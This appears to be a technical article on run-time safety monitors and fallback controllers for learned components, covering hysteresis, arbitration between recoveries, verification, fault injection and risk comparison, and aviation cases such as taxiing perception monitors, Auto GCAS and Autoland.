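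The dwell time should apply only to returning control to the network. Some switching systems require a minimum time between any two switches, which would be dangerous here. If the network made an error just after regaining control, a two-second minimum would let the aircraft drift 0.88 metres before the backup could act.

A fixed dwell time can also end during a lull in a continuing problem. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) describes a stricter condition, under which a data-driven controller regains control only after the risk has stayed acceptable for T seconds. Any new danger restarts the count.

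Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, base the return on how soon another takeover is likely. They tested their design on a simulated local power grid with a neural network controlling the voltage. The backup returns control only if:

h ≥ mη|ḣ|

where h is the safety margin, ḣ is its rate of change, η is the time between checks, and m is the number of checks for which the network should keep control. A second condition keeps every state variable far enough from its limits. For the taxiing aircraft, let h be the distance left before the 1.5-metre limit, with m = 20 and η = 0.1 seconds. If h is changing at 0.44 metres per second, the aircraft needs a margin of 0.88 metres, so it must be within 0.62 metres of the centreline.

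This rule is an estimate, because the margin may shrink faster once the network is steering. Using the highest possible rate of change would guarantee the full period, but Damare and colleagues warn that this may keep the backup in control longer than desired. In the taxiing example, the backup could stay in control permanently. An aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second with its nose 10 degrees off the line moves sideways at 0.87 metres per second. At that rate, the rule would require a margin of 1.74 metres, which is more than the 1.5 metres between the centreline and the limit. The estimate is acceptable because the takeover rule still protects the system if control returns too early.

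Extra hysteresis is sometimes unnecessary. Jäger and colleagues tested three sizes of return region in their simulation with wheel slip and found no systematic difference. The thresholds for taking and returning control were already far apart, because the robot had to come well inside the region where the backup would take over. Their rule for moving between backups also prevents chatter, because the robot can switch only to a backup with a faster recovery and soon runs out of faster ones.

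Hysteresis and dwell times do not remove the cause of the problem. If the shadow stays, the aircraft with thresholds at 0.3 and 1 metre will weave between them about every 3.2 seconds. A better release condition would also test the network, for example by letting it run without steering and comparing its estimates with satellite positions for several seconds. After repeated takeovers, the system could latch the takeover until a person intervenes. The backup would then need to remain in control or reach a safe state, so it could not rely on an inertial position estimate that is accurate for only a few seconds.

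### Conflicting fallbacks

A system with several monitors may detect several violations at once, and their fallbacks may conflict. Combining the commands does not resolve the conflict, because the average of a climb and a descent is level flight, which may be the one path that both recovery functions were trying to avoid. F3269 therefore requires a single source of commands. The safety monitor normally chooses that source, though Nagarajan and colleagues accept that some designers will leave the choice to the switch. The monitors can vote on a response, or each can recommend its own.

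Before ranking the alarms, the system should check whether they are reliable and whether it can safely act on them. Hobbs and colleagues describe a failure monitor, which blocks responses that rely on outdated data or data from failed sensors, and an interlock monitor, which blocks manoeuvres that would be harmful at that moment. For example, a robot attached to another machine may damage both if it moves away suddenly.

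One priority rule copies human pilots, who deal with the most critical danger first. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, which came from NASA research, uses this rule to choose between its monitors and recovery functions. It keeps them separate, so engineers can verify or replace each one on its own. The drawback, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, is that the system may break a lower-priority limit to respect a higher-priority one. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence (a virtual boundary it must not cross), it avoids the ground first and may then cross the geofence. That is clearly the right choice if empty fields lie beyond the boundary, but less clearly so if a busy airport does.

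The priority rule also depends on what "most critical" means, since the soonest violation may not be the worst. The ranking can change during the response. A climb away from the ground may bring the aircraft close enough to other traffic that traffic becomes the more urgent danger, and the descent that follows makes the ground urgent again. The system then switches back and forth between two backups, so the priority rule needs hysteresis too.

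An integrated design avoids some of these conflicts by checking each possible manoeuvre against every limit. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System does this for the ground and other aircraft. It rules out manoeuvres that would hit the ground and chooses one of the rest that avoids the other aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues note that this works better than separate systems but costs much more and takes much longer to develop. The number of cases grows quickly with the number of monitors. Five monitors can raise alarms in 31 combinations, 26 of which involve more than one alarm.

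Designers can prevent other conflicts by making the fallbacks act in a fixed order. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes an aircraft with three layers of protection. One handles collision avoidance and the geofence, another monitors limits such as airspeed and angle of attack, and the third is a human safety pilot. The collision and geofence layer must operate within the thresholds of the other two. For example, if it acts 300 metres from the geofence and the pilot intervenes at 100 metres, it has at least 3.3 seconds to turn an aircraft flying at 60 metres per second before the pilot needs to act. This order is not fully reliable, because nobody can specify exactly when a person will intervene.

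A similar problem arises in safety filters, because constraints that are safe individually may be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a robot can move forwards or backwards at velocity u, with forwards positive. One obstacle is 2 metres ahead and approaching at 2 metres per second, and another is standing still 1 metre behind. If a gap may shrink each second by at most half its length, the front obstacle requires u ≤ −1 and the rear one requires u ≥ −0.5, so no velocity satisfies both.

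*Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems* (2025) lets the filter relax its constraints for a penalty, which is larger for objects that are close or approaching fast. If the robot's filter penalises the square of each violation and gives the front obstacle nine times the weight of the rear one, it outputs u = −0.95. This almost satisfies the front constraint but violates the rear one by 0.45 metres per second. The robot gets a sensible command, but the filter's proof of safety no longer applies.

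Arbitration between recovery functions remains largely unsolved. Priority rules and weights determine which limit the system sacrifices, but they do not show that the remaining recovery functions will still work after the chosen manoeuvre. An integrated design can check this only for the dangers its designers included. The problem is harder when one alarm concerns information that another recovery function needs. For instance, an aircraft may near a geofence just as its position estimate fails. The geofence function would turn the aircraft back, but it cannot determine which way to turn without a reliable position.

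## Testing the response and learning from its use

Monitors, switches and backup controllers can all fail, so engineers have to show that adding them makes the system safer. Brat and Pai list what this requires in their recommendations for NASA. Three of the requirements apply directly to the monitor and the fallback:

- The fallback must be correct and safe from any viable state in which the monitor may trigger it.
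- Conditions that make the learned component fail must not disable the monitor or the fallback.
- Developers must identify and mitigate any hazard that the monitor itself contributes to.

Requiring a safe response from "any viable state" is demanding. A taxiing aircraft that brakes safely from the centreline in the dry must also brake safely from a metre to one side, in the rain, halfway through a turn. Brat and Pai also want developers to check that the operating domain assumed for the monitor and the fallback matches the one in service. They leave the choice of methods to developers and regulators.

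Hazards created by the response are easy to overlook because they can arise when every part works as designed. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* uses a method for finding them command by command. For an emergency brake command, analysts ask what happens if it is missing, unnecessary, mistimed or released too soon. Unnecessary braking, for example, might leave the aircraft stopped in front of another that is landing.

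An accident in May 1997 shows how serious an inappropriate response can be. The pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. A monitor, working as specified, treated accurate readings of this motion as faulty data and triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main instruments.

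### Proof and reachability analysis

Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" A second monitor would need a third to check it, so the usual answer is to keep the monitor and switch simple enough to prove correct. Cofer's taxiing design has three position estimates and three speed commands. If each estimate is either available or not, there are eight combinations, or 24 once we include the command in force. A program can examine all 24, and every transition between them, for a rule such as:

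□(no estimate available → halt)

Cofer's team generated the switching logic from formal specifications, together with a proof that the logic meets them. The proof covers only the logic, so if the satellite receiver marks a wrong position as good, the logic will still use it.

Engineers often verify each part separately and then combine the proofs. Suppose the monitor is guaranteed to report drift within 0.1 seconds, and the switch is guaranteed to apply the brakes within another 0.2 seconds. The proof for the brakes can then assume a delay of at most 0.3 seconds. If the camera delivers only two images a second, the monitor may not report drift within 0.1 seconds, so the combined proof no longer holds.

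Reachability analysis checks the fallback from a range of states at once. Suppose the aircraft may be moving at up to 5.5 metres per second, heading up to 6 degrees off the line, and the brakes slow it at a rate of at least 2 metres per second squared. In the worst case it rolls 1.65 metres before the brakes act and 7.56 metres afterwards. If its heading stays the same, it moves 0.96 metres sideways, so an alarm at 0.5 metres keeps it within the 1.5-metre limit.

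A single test at typical values could be misleading. At 5 metres per second, 5 degrees and a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft moves only 0.57 metres sideways, so an alarm at 0.9 metres looks safe. The analysis also has a weakness, because somebody has to choose the ranges. If a slippery surface limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft could move 1.75 metres sideways and cross the limit even from the centreline.

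For more complicated machines, programs usually compute a simple shape, such as a box, that contains all the reachable states. Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that finds a box with one simulation of a related system that has twice as many variables. The box also contains states that the machine cannot reach, so the analysis may reject a safe fallback. It will not accept an unsafe one unless the real machine departs from the model.

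Proof is harder when a neural network defines the safe set. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes two common approaches. One translates the network and the safety conditions into a logical formula or an optimisation problem for a solver. The other evaluates the network at a grid of points and covers the gaps between them by using a limit on how fast the network's output can change. For example, if the output changes by at most 2 per metre and the points along a line are 0.1 metres apart, an output of at least 0.1 at every point means that the output is never negative between them. The paper's method checks the network during operation, over a limited period ahead, so it does not need to cover every state beforehand.

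### Fault injection and simulation

Because a proof covers only a model, engineers also have to test the system as built. In fault injection, they introduce a fault on purpose and observe the response. They might freeze a camera image, add two metres to a position estimate, change a bit in memory or delay a message. They should record whether the monitor raised an alarm, how long it took, and whether the system reached a safe state and stayed there. They should also inject faults into the monitor, the switch and the backup, including some that start after the fallback has begun.

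Such tests can estimate how often a monitor misses dangerous failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses at most 1 per cent of them, engineers need it to catch all of 299 injected faults, or 472 out of 473. The estimate applies in service only if the injected faults are a fair sample of the real ones. Engineers can inject only the faults they think of, and flipping a bit is much easier than reproducing an odd combination of shadow and worn paint.

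Cofer's team produced more natural errors by using badly trained networks. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Collins Aerospace describes the result as a simulated defect. The monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe, which shows that it can handle a network that is often badly wrong. A well-trained network makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to detect.

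*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) reports evidence of this problem from a driving simulator. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used lidar to trigger emergency braking. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and ran each version without the monitor until the car crashed or reached its destination. They then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor switched on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. They measured the monitor's coverage, which is the share of crashes it prevented.

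They found that improving the network could lower the monitor's coverage. A better network has fewer crashes, but a larger share of those that remain may be of kinds the monitor cannot prevent. Further training can therefore make the car less safe even when it makes the network itself safer. Suppose a network alone would cause 100 crashes in a million kilometres and the monitor prevents 90 per cent of them, which leaves 10. If training cuts the 100 to 40 but coverage falls to 70 per cent, 12 crashes remain.

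The replay method allows a fair comparison because each version meets exactly the same situations with and without the monitor. But it leaves out any harm from false alarms, such as rear-end collisions, because the monitor could not brake earlier in the run.

A design can also pass in simulation and then fail on real ground, as happened with the path-following robot. Tests on real machines can introduce the response in stages. In the NASA flight tests that Ancel (2024) describes, researchers first checked whether the onboard system could mitigate several hazards, and later let its commands direct the aircraft.

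### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one event disables several parts that were meant to protect against each other's failure. If low sun blinds the only camera, the network loses the centreline, and a monitor that uses the same camera may be unable to detect the problem. The monitor in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) takes the same inputs as the network it monitors and predicts the risk of relying on the network's output. It can learn which kinds of input the network handles badly, but a misleading input may cause both to fail.

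Using different sensors helps, but their estimates can still depend on one another. In Cofer's design, the image-processing estimate can reset the satellite position, and the inertial estimate starts from the best estimate available. If the image-processing program mistook a line of sealant for the centreline, its error could pass to the other two estimates, and all three would then agree on the wrong position.

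Parts may also share a power supply, a computer, a clock or a mistaken requirement. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel on a flight from Hong Kong to London, although other tanks held plenty. The computer that controlled the movement of fuel could no longer send commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. This rule probably existed to prevent false alarms.

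Brat and Pai ask developers to identify and manage dependencies between the monitor and the system it observes. Fault injection can help if testers disrupt something both depend on, for instance by covering a shared camera or cutting the common power supply. Injecting faults into the monitor and the system separately will miss failures that affect both at once.

### Comparing the risks

Brat and Pai want responses to be "risk-informed", which means weighing the cost of a failed response against the benefit of a successful one. A simple formula allows a rough comparison:

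residual risk = λ[m + (1 − m)f] + αh

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures, m is the chance that the monitor misses one, f is the chance that the fallback fails after an alarm, α is the false-alarm rate, and h is the chance that a needless fallback does harm. The first term is the harm the response fails to prevent, and the second is the harm it causes.

As an illustration, let λ be 0.001 per hour, m and f both 0.01, and α 0.01 per hour. The table compares a setting where a needless fallback is nearly harmless with one where it does harm once in a hundred times:

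| Harmful events per hour | h = 0.0001 | h = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures not prevented | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Harm from needless fallbacks | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.000021 | 0.00012 |

Without the response, the risk would be 0.001 per hour in both settings. The response reduces it by a factor of about 48 in the first setting and about 8 in the second, where needless fallbacks cause five-sixths of the remaining harm. If h were above about 0.098, the system would be safer without the response. The same monitor and fallback could therefore be acceptable on a quiet taxiway but cause most of the risk on a motorway.

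The best trigger threshold also depends on the setting. Suppose a less sensitive threshold halves the false-alarm rate but doubles the chance of a miss. The total rises from 0.000021 to 0.00003 in the first setting and falls from 0.00012 to 0.00008 in the second. Brat and Pai suggest that a more safety-critical monitor may be allowed more false alarms, but this is reasonable only where a needless fallback does little harm.

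Common causes can greatly increase the first term. If one dangerous failure in ten also stops the monitor from detecting it, m rises from 0.01 to about 0.11, and the rate of unprevented failures rises nearly sixfold, to 0.00012 per hour. Removing the shared cause would reduce this rate far more than making the monitor perfect for the other nine failures, which would reduce it by only about 8 per cent.

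The formula treats all harmful events as equally serious, and it needs figures that are hard to obtain. With the values above, 1,000 hours of operation would produce about ten false alarms but only one dangerous failure. Engineers can soon estimate α from operating experience, but they would need about 299,000 hours to see the 299 failures that would support the figure for m. Until then, their estimate of m depends on injected faults and simulation.

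### After an event

Brat and Pai want the system to record monitoring data so that analysts can diagnose failures, investigate incidents and find early signs of trouble. A useful record would include the sensor data from before the alarm, the monitor's readings, the learned component's commands and the commands that reached the brakes or steering. It should also identify the software version, because a later version may behave differently.

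A successful fallback makes it harder to tell whether the alarm was necessary, because nobody sees what would have happened without the fallback. Analysts can investigate this by replaying the event in simulation and letting the learned component continue. They should also look for occasions when the system came close to a limit without an alarm, since a count of fallbacks leaves out missed detections.

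Engineers then need to inspect the system to find out whether the cause of the violation was a damaged part, a software error or conditions that the system was never designed for. They also have to check the parts that the fallback used, because an emergency stop can overheat brakes or damage tyres. Brat and Pai want abnormal readings, including false alarms and missed violations, to trigger a test of the monitoring system itself.

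Before the system returns to service, engineers should correct the cause of the violation or exclude the conditions that led to it. The monitor and the fallback must both be ready to work again. If the fault was intermittent and nobody can reproduce it, a successful restart is weak evidence that it is gone. Restricting the system to conditions where it can operate without the suspect part would be safer.

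It is less clear how much engineers should retest after a software change. Zheng and colleagues suggest that they may need to recheck only the affected part if the update still meets its agreed interface. Hobbs and colleagues say that engineers do not need to verify the safety mechanism again after a change to the main controller. This is true when a proof shows that the mechanism will keep the system safe whatever the controller does, but not when the safety case relies on measured coverage, because Terrosi and colleagues showed that coverage depends on the controller. Most monitors for learned perception rely on measured coverage, so engineers should test the whole system again after retraining the network.

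### Repairing the controller from violation data

Recorded violations can also serve as training data. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, tested this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. One neural network controlled the drone, and another supplied a barrier function B, which is meant to prove that the drone stays safe. B must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. While it is zero or more, it must also satisfy the safety filter's control barrier condition, which here is:

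Ḃ + B ≥ 0

The monitor flagged states where the drone was unsafe and states where B broke one of its conditions. The researchers added the flagged states to the training data and retrained both networks to reduce the violations. A simpler monitor, used for comparison, flagged only states that were already unsafe, when a better command may come too late to help.

The researchers collected the data from 1,000 simulated runs and tested each repaired controller in 50 more:

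| Controller | States flagged for retraining | Share of time the drone was safe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 93.99% |
| Repaired with the simple monitor | 878 | 96.61% |
| Repaired with the barrier monitor | 548 | 99.13% |

The barrier monitor cut the unsafe time by 86 per cent, against 44 per cent for the simple one, with fewer flagged states. A third monitor, which predicted how soon a violation might occur, reached 99.06 per cent with only 146 states. Flagging states where the drone can still avoid a collision seems to matter more than collecting many violations.

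The repaired drone would still not be fit for service on its own, because it is unsafe 0.87 per cent of the time, or about one second in every two minutes. The repair raised the share of time that the condition on Ḃ held from 45.38 to 90.66 per cent, but a barrier function proves safety only if the condition always holds. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for a repaired controller and accept that retraining could in principle make it worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90 per cent of the time.

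All the violations in this experiment happened in simulation, where a collision does no harm. Service records of a reasonably safe system will contain few violations, so engineers would have to recreate each one in a simulator and vary it to get enough training data. They should keep some of the variations for testing, because a controller that handles the recorded event may still fail on similar ones.

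## How aircraft respond

The safe fallback for an aircraft changes during the flight. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop. During take-off it can stop only up to a certain speed, and above that it has to fly, even if an engine has failed. In cruise it cannot stop, so it has to keep flying, for example by circling, until it can land.

### Take-off

Suppose an airliner on a 2,000-metre runway accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and lifts off at 75 metres per second. Something fails at speed v. The crew takes two seconds to react, and the brakes then slow the aircraft at 3 metres per second squared. It can stop on the runway if:

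v²/4 + 2v + v²/6 ≤ 2000

The three terms are the distance already covered, the distance during the reaction and the braking distance. The limit is about 67 metres per second. If the fault is an engine failure that halves the acceleration, the aircraft can still reach its lift-off speed before the runway ends if:

v²/4 + (75² − v²)/2 ≤ 2000

The crew must stop if the aircraft is moving slower than 57 metres per second and must take off if it is moving faster than 67. Between those speeds, they can do either. Pilots therefore fix a decision speed, called V₁, before they start the takeoff run.

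A monitor that always responded by braking would be dangerous. If it triggered at 70 metres per second and braking began after the same two-second delay, the aircraft would run off the end of the runway at about 119 km/h. On a slippery runway where the brakes manage only 1 metre per second squared, the highest speed from which the aircraft can stop falls to 50 metres per second. Between 50 and 57 metres per second, it can neither stop nor take off. No fallback is safe in that range, so the crew has to prevent the situation beforehand by carrying a lighter load or using a longer runway.

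In 2020, Cofer listed the decisions to reject a take-off and to abandon a landing and go around as further problems for learned components. Both are harder than taxiing because the monitor has to choose between two manoeuvres, and the wrong choice can cause an accident.

### Taxiing with learned perception

Learned perception is easier to try out during taxiing because the aircraft can nearly always brake. The Collins Aerospace design that Cofer presented chooses among NORMAL, SLOW and HALT commands based on the aircraft's current position and a prediction of where it would stop.

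The SLOW command lets an aircraft get further from the centreline before it has to brake to a stop. For example, an aircraft rolling at 5 metres per second, with its nose 5 degrees off the line and brakes that slow it at 2 metres per second squared, needs 6.25 metres to stop. It moves 0.54 metres sideways over that distance, so it has to start braking by the time it is 0.96 metres from the centreline to stay within the 1.5-metre limit. At half the speed, it moves only 0.14 metres sideways while stopping, so it can wait until it is 1.36 metres from the centreline.

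Besides its three position monitors, the design has a fourth that checks whether the camera images resemble the training data. This monitor is meant to let the aircraft recover from a temporary SLOW or HALT. Using it to decide when to lift the restriction is better than relying on position alone, though a network can also be wrong about familiar-looking images. Cofer gave no rates of failure or unnecessary stops.

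In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) simulated a Cessna 208B taxiing at a constant 5 metres per second. They computed its backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the aircraft will leave the runway if the network keeps steering, for morning, evening and night, each with clear and overcast skies. They then used camera images from states in the tube to train a failure detector, which triggers a fallback controller.

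This approach targets errors that endanger the aircraft. If the network's position estimate is always two metres out, the controller steers until the estimate reads zero, and the aircraft settles two metres from the centreline. On the simulated runway, that is still eight metres from the edge, so a monitor that measured the network's error would raise an unnecessary alarm. But a smaller error could be disastrous if the aircraft were already near the edge and pointing outwards. The detector did better than alternatives that relied on the network's error or its uncertainty.

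The detector also came with a statistical guarantee on the share of failures it catches. Like the other guarantees of this kind, it holds only for conditions like those in the calibration data, which covered six combinations of light and cloud but no rain, snow or dirty lens. The detector also uses the same camera image as the network, so a single fault can affect both.

The NASA monitor described by He and Schumann (2024) chooses between two trained networks using a map of where each performs well. One network was good overall but had a small bias on one side of the centreline. The other was better on that side but made large errors far out on the opposite side. The switch can be gradual, to avoid jolting the aircraft, and separate rules keep the monitor from switching back and forth repeatedly.

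Making the map takes time because each simulated run down the runway lasts about three minutes, which limits one computer to about 480 runs a day. An algorithm therefore picks each new test case, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. The analysis also showed that a training set contained no examples of an aircraft entering halfway along the runway. A second network is a useful backup for weaknesses particular to the first, but it doesn't help if low sun blinds the camera that supplies both.

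This work dates from 2020 to 2024, and the Cessna and NASA studies both ran in the X-Plane flight simulator. None of it provides a failure rate from real taxiing.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which guards against human error, is the best example with a service record. It steers an F-16 fighter away from the ground when the pilot is about to crash into it. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system, and it entered service in late 2014. In run-time assurance terms, the pilot is the primary controller, which nobody can verify, and a simple automatic manoeuvre is the backup.

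In May 2016, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a trainee pilot who had passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned of the altitude, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for the trainee to recover. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

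No warning could have worked in time. At that average rate of descent, the aircraft would fall 3,000 feet in 3.3 seconds. A pilot who passes out in this way stays unconscious for 12 seconds on average and then needs another 15 to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

The F-16 version has a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull at 5g. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, although a computer could search for a better escape in each situation. Pilots also recognise the manoeuvre from their training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made them view the system much more favourably. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft, which have less performance to spare, may choose from three or more manoeuvres. A common rule is to wait until only one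 escape is left and then use it.

The height the pull-up needs follows from the flight model in Singletary and colleagues, if the speed stays constant:

Δh = (v²/g) ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1))

Here v is the speed, γ is the angle of the dive, and n is the pull in multiples of g. At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 450 metres of altitude in a 5g pull. If it first takes a second to roll level, it loses another 177 metres. It must therefore start the recovery at least 627 metres above the ground, and higher still if the terrain rises ahead. Auto GCAS continuously makes this kind of prediction of its recovery path, compares the path with a stored terrain map plus a buffer, and acts when the two meet.

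### How late is late enough

Starting the recovery early would be safer if the pilot were unconscious, but it would infuriate an alert pilot who was diving on purpose. Engineers therefore needed to know when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at many combinations of speed, dive angle, bank and g-force, and started an aggressive recovery at the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was.

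The researchers measured the results as time available, where zero means that the recovery would just scrape the ground. They derived a criterion of 1.5 seconds from the pilots' choices. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would have acted by then.

In the 45-degree dive, the aircraft descends 265 metres in 1.5 seconds. The recovery must therefore start between 627 and 892 metres above the ground. If it starts lower, the aircraft crashes, and if it starts higher, the pilot has a reason to switch the system off. Errors in the map, the position and the predicted manoeuvre all have to fit within this band. In a 10-degree dive at the same speed, the band is only 65 metres deep, which helps to explain why pilots can select a second mode for low flying, with smaller buffers and less protection.

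The 1.5 seconds is a comfort threshold for human pilots, and a learned controller has no such threshold. Engineers could run the same dives with a neural network in control and record how late it normally recovers, but it might recover later than any pilot would. If it did, they would have to either keep the criterion and accept more interventions or retrain the network to recover earlier.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

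The designers of Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system, put its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Do no harm comes first because the system's response could itself cause a crash. For example, if the navigation system failed and gave the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) for the manoeuvre to work. To avoid interfering, it also stays inactive during landings. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, start one themselves, or turn the whole system off. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance, and that the off switch increased their trust.

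Because of this order, the system allows some crashes it might have prevented. This is reasonable when the primary controller is a trained pilot who is nearly always right and can handle the cases where the system does not intervene. With a learned controller and nobody aboard, the same exclusions would leave the aircraft unprotected. Designers would need another fallback for each excluded condition or would have to keep the aircraft out of it.

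### The record of saves

Published counts of saves differ, probably because they are from different dates. AFRL credited the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an account whose latest confirmed save was in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which is undated, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 and 13. The fullest count is from the Air Force Safety Center in 2022, as reported in The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). It covers 12 F-16s and three F-22 fighters, with the F-22s saved in 2016, 2020 and 2021. The Aviationist was still citing that total of 15 aircraft in November 2025.

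Fifteen saves are strong evidence that the system works when it activates, particularly where the pilot was unconscious. They are weaker evidence about how often it fails, because the counts don't include the crashes it missed or the recoveries it started needlessly. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such accidents. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* gives Safety Center figures showing the software on all active F-22s and nearly all of the Air Force's F-35As, but on only about two-thirds of its F-16s.

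Other fleets have been slower to adopt such a system. The US Navy and Marine Corps lost several F/A-18 Hornets between 2010 and 2016, and then developed a version of the system for the older models. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, covering 177 test points. On 16 of those flights, over desert and mountains, crews checked only for false warnings and needless recoveries. The system first gives visual and spoken warnings, and acts only if the pilot misses them all. It cannot move the Hornet's manual throttles, so it recovers the aircraft using only the flight controls. The testers found only minor anomalies, and NAVAIR planned to introduce the system from early 2026.

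The newer Super Hornets and Growlers still had only ground-collision warnings, with no automatic recovery, when a Growler hit terrain near Mount Rainier in October 2024, killing its crew of two. Investigators had not released their findings when Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) appeared, but the Navy accepts in its budget documents that automatic recovery could have prevented several earlier fatal accidents. By September 2026 the Navy was ready to begin installing automatic recovery, according to Aviation Week.

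Auto GCAS does not prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24 per cent of F-16 losses. An integrated system that handles both ground and mid-air collisions passed its flight tests in 2017, but AFRL later said that the system lacked a suitable encrypted data link for sharing each aircraft's position, speed and altitude. A map can supply the location of the ground, but avoiding another fighter requires live information from outside the aircraft, so a fallback that relies on this information can be no more reliable than the link.

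### Safety filters in flight

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot entirely alone until the last moment and then takes over completely. The safety filter that Singletary and colleagues published in 2026, after flying it on the X-62 VISTA in September 2024, intervenes earlier and more gently. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command in proportions that depend on the safety margin h:

λ = e^(−βh)

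λ is the backup command's share of control, and β sets how close to the limit the filter starts to have a noticeable effect. If β is 0.01 per metre, the backup command has about 5 per cent of control at a margin of 300 metres, 37 per cent at 100 metres and all of it at zero.

In one test, the aircraft had to stay between 18,700 and 22,700 feet. The pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor, and the filter kept the aircraft within both limits. The researchers wanted the filter to restrict only movement towards a limit, to avoid changes abrupt enough for the pilot to feel, and to leave the pilot some control throughout. They tuned the backup turn partly using pilots' comments about how it felt.

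A gradual filter suits a level ceiling in open sky, where giving up a few hundred feet matters little. It suits low flying less well because it would begin to resist the pilot well above the ground, which the 1.5-second criterion is meant to prevent. Its model also leaves out wind and treats the aircraft as a point. The VISTA can fly under the control of an AI pilot, and testing the filter with one is the obvious next experiment. An AI pilot may exploit a weakness in the filter that a human pilot would not think of, even when trying to break the limits.

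### The pilot as a second layer

On the Hornet, the pilot gets the first chance to respond and the automatic system gets the second. With a learned autopilot, the order can be reversed, so that an automatic recovery acts first and the pilot handles whatever it misses. If the automatic recovery fails in 2 out of 100 emergencies and an alert pilot rescues 90% of those, the overall failure rate is 2 in 1,000, a tenth of what it would be without the pilot.

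This calculation only works if the pilot is a separate layer. In the 2016 rescue, the emergency was the pilot's loss of consciousness, so the pilot could not also have been the backup. The two layers can also become dependent more gradually, if pilots come to rely on the automatic system. In AFRL's *F-35s begin Auto GCAS test flights*, the test director, Tucker Hamilton, warns that pilots must fly as though the system were not there.

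Pilots also do work that is not counted in the failure calculations. They notice when an automatic recovery is a mistake and interrupt it. They must also take back control afterwards, because Auto GCAS ends its manoeuvre as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. If the trainee had stayed unconscious, the F-16 might have needed rescuing repeatedly until it ran out of fuel. After a recovery, someone also has to decide where to land and tell air traffic control.

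Automatic emergency landing takes over that last part. In September 2026 the American and European regulators, the FAA and EASA, approved such a system for the PC-12 PRO, a single-engine turboprop. If the pilot is incapacitated, the system can choose an airport, communicate with controllers and land (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Its safe state is standing still on the ground, the same as for a taxiing aircraft.

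Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports only one recorded activation in a real emergency, which succeeded. A system that worked only half the time would have a 50% chance of succeeding in a single emergency, so for now the evidence that Autoland is reliable has to come from testing. Autoland also takes over when the pilot has failed but the aircraft is otherwise healthy, whereas an unmanned aircraft whose learned perception has failed may lack the information it needs to land automatically.

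### Ending the flight

Unlike an airliner, an aircraft with nobody aboard can be brought down deliberately. Flight termination means ending the flight at once, for instance by cutting the engine or releasing a parachute, and accepting the loss of the aircraft. ALAADy (Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery), a project of the German Aerospace Center, designed its operations around flight termination. It studied unmanned freight aircraft that would carry about a tonne at low altitude over thinly populated country, where a crash would destroy the aircraft and its cargo but would be unlikely to hurt anyone.

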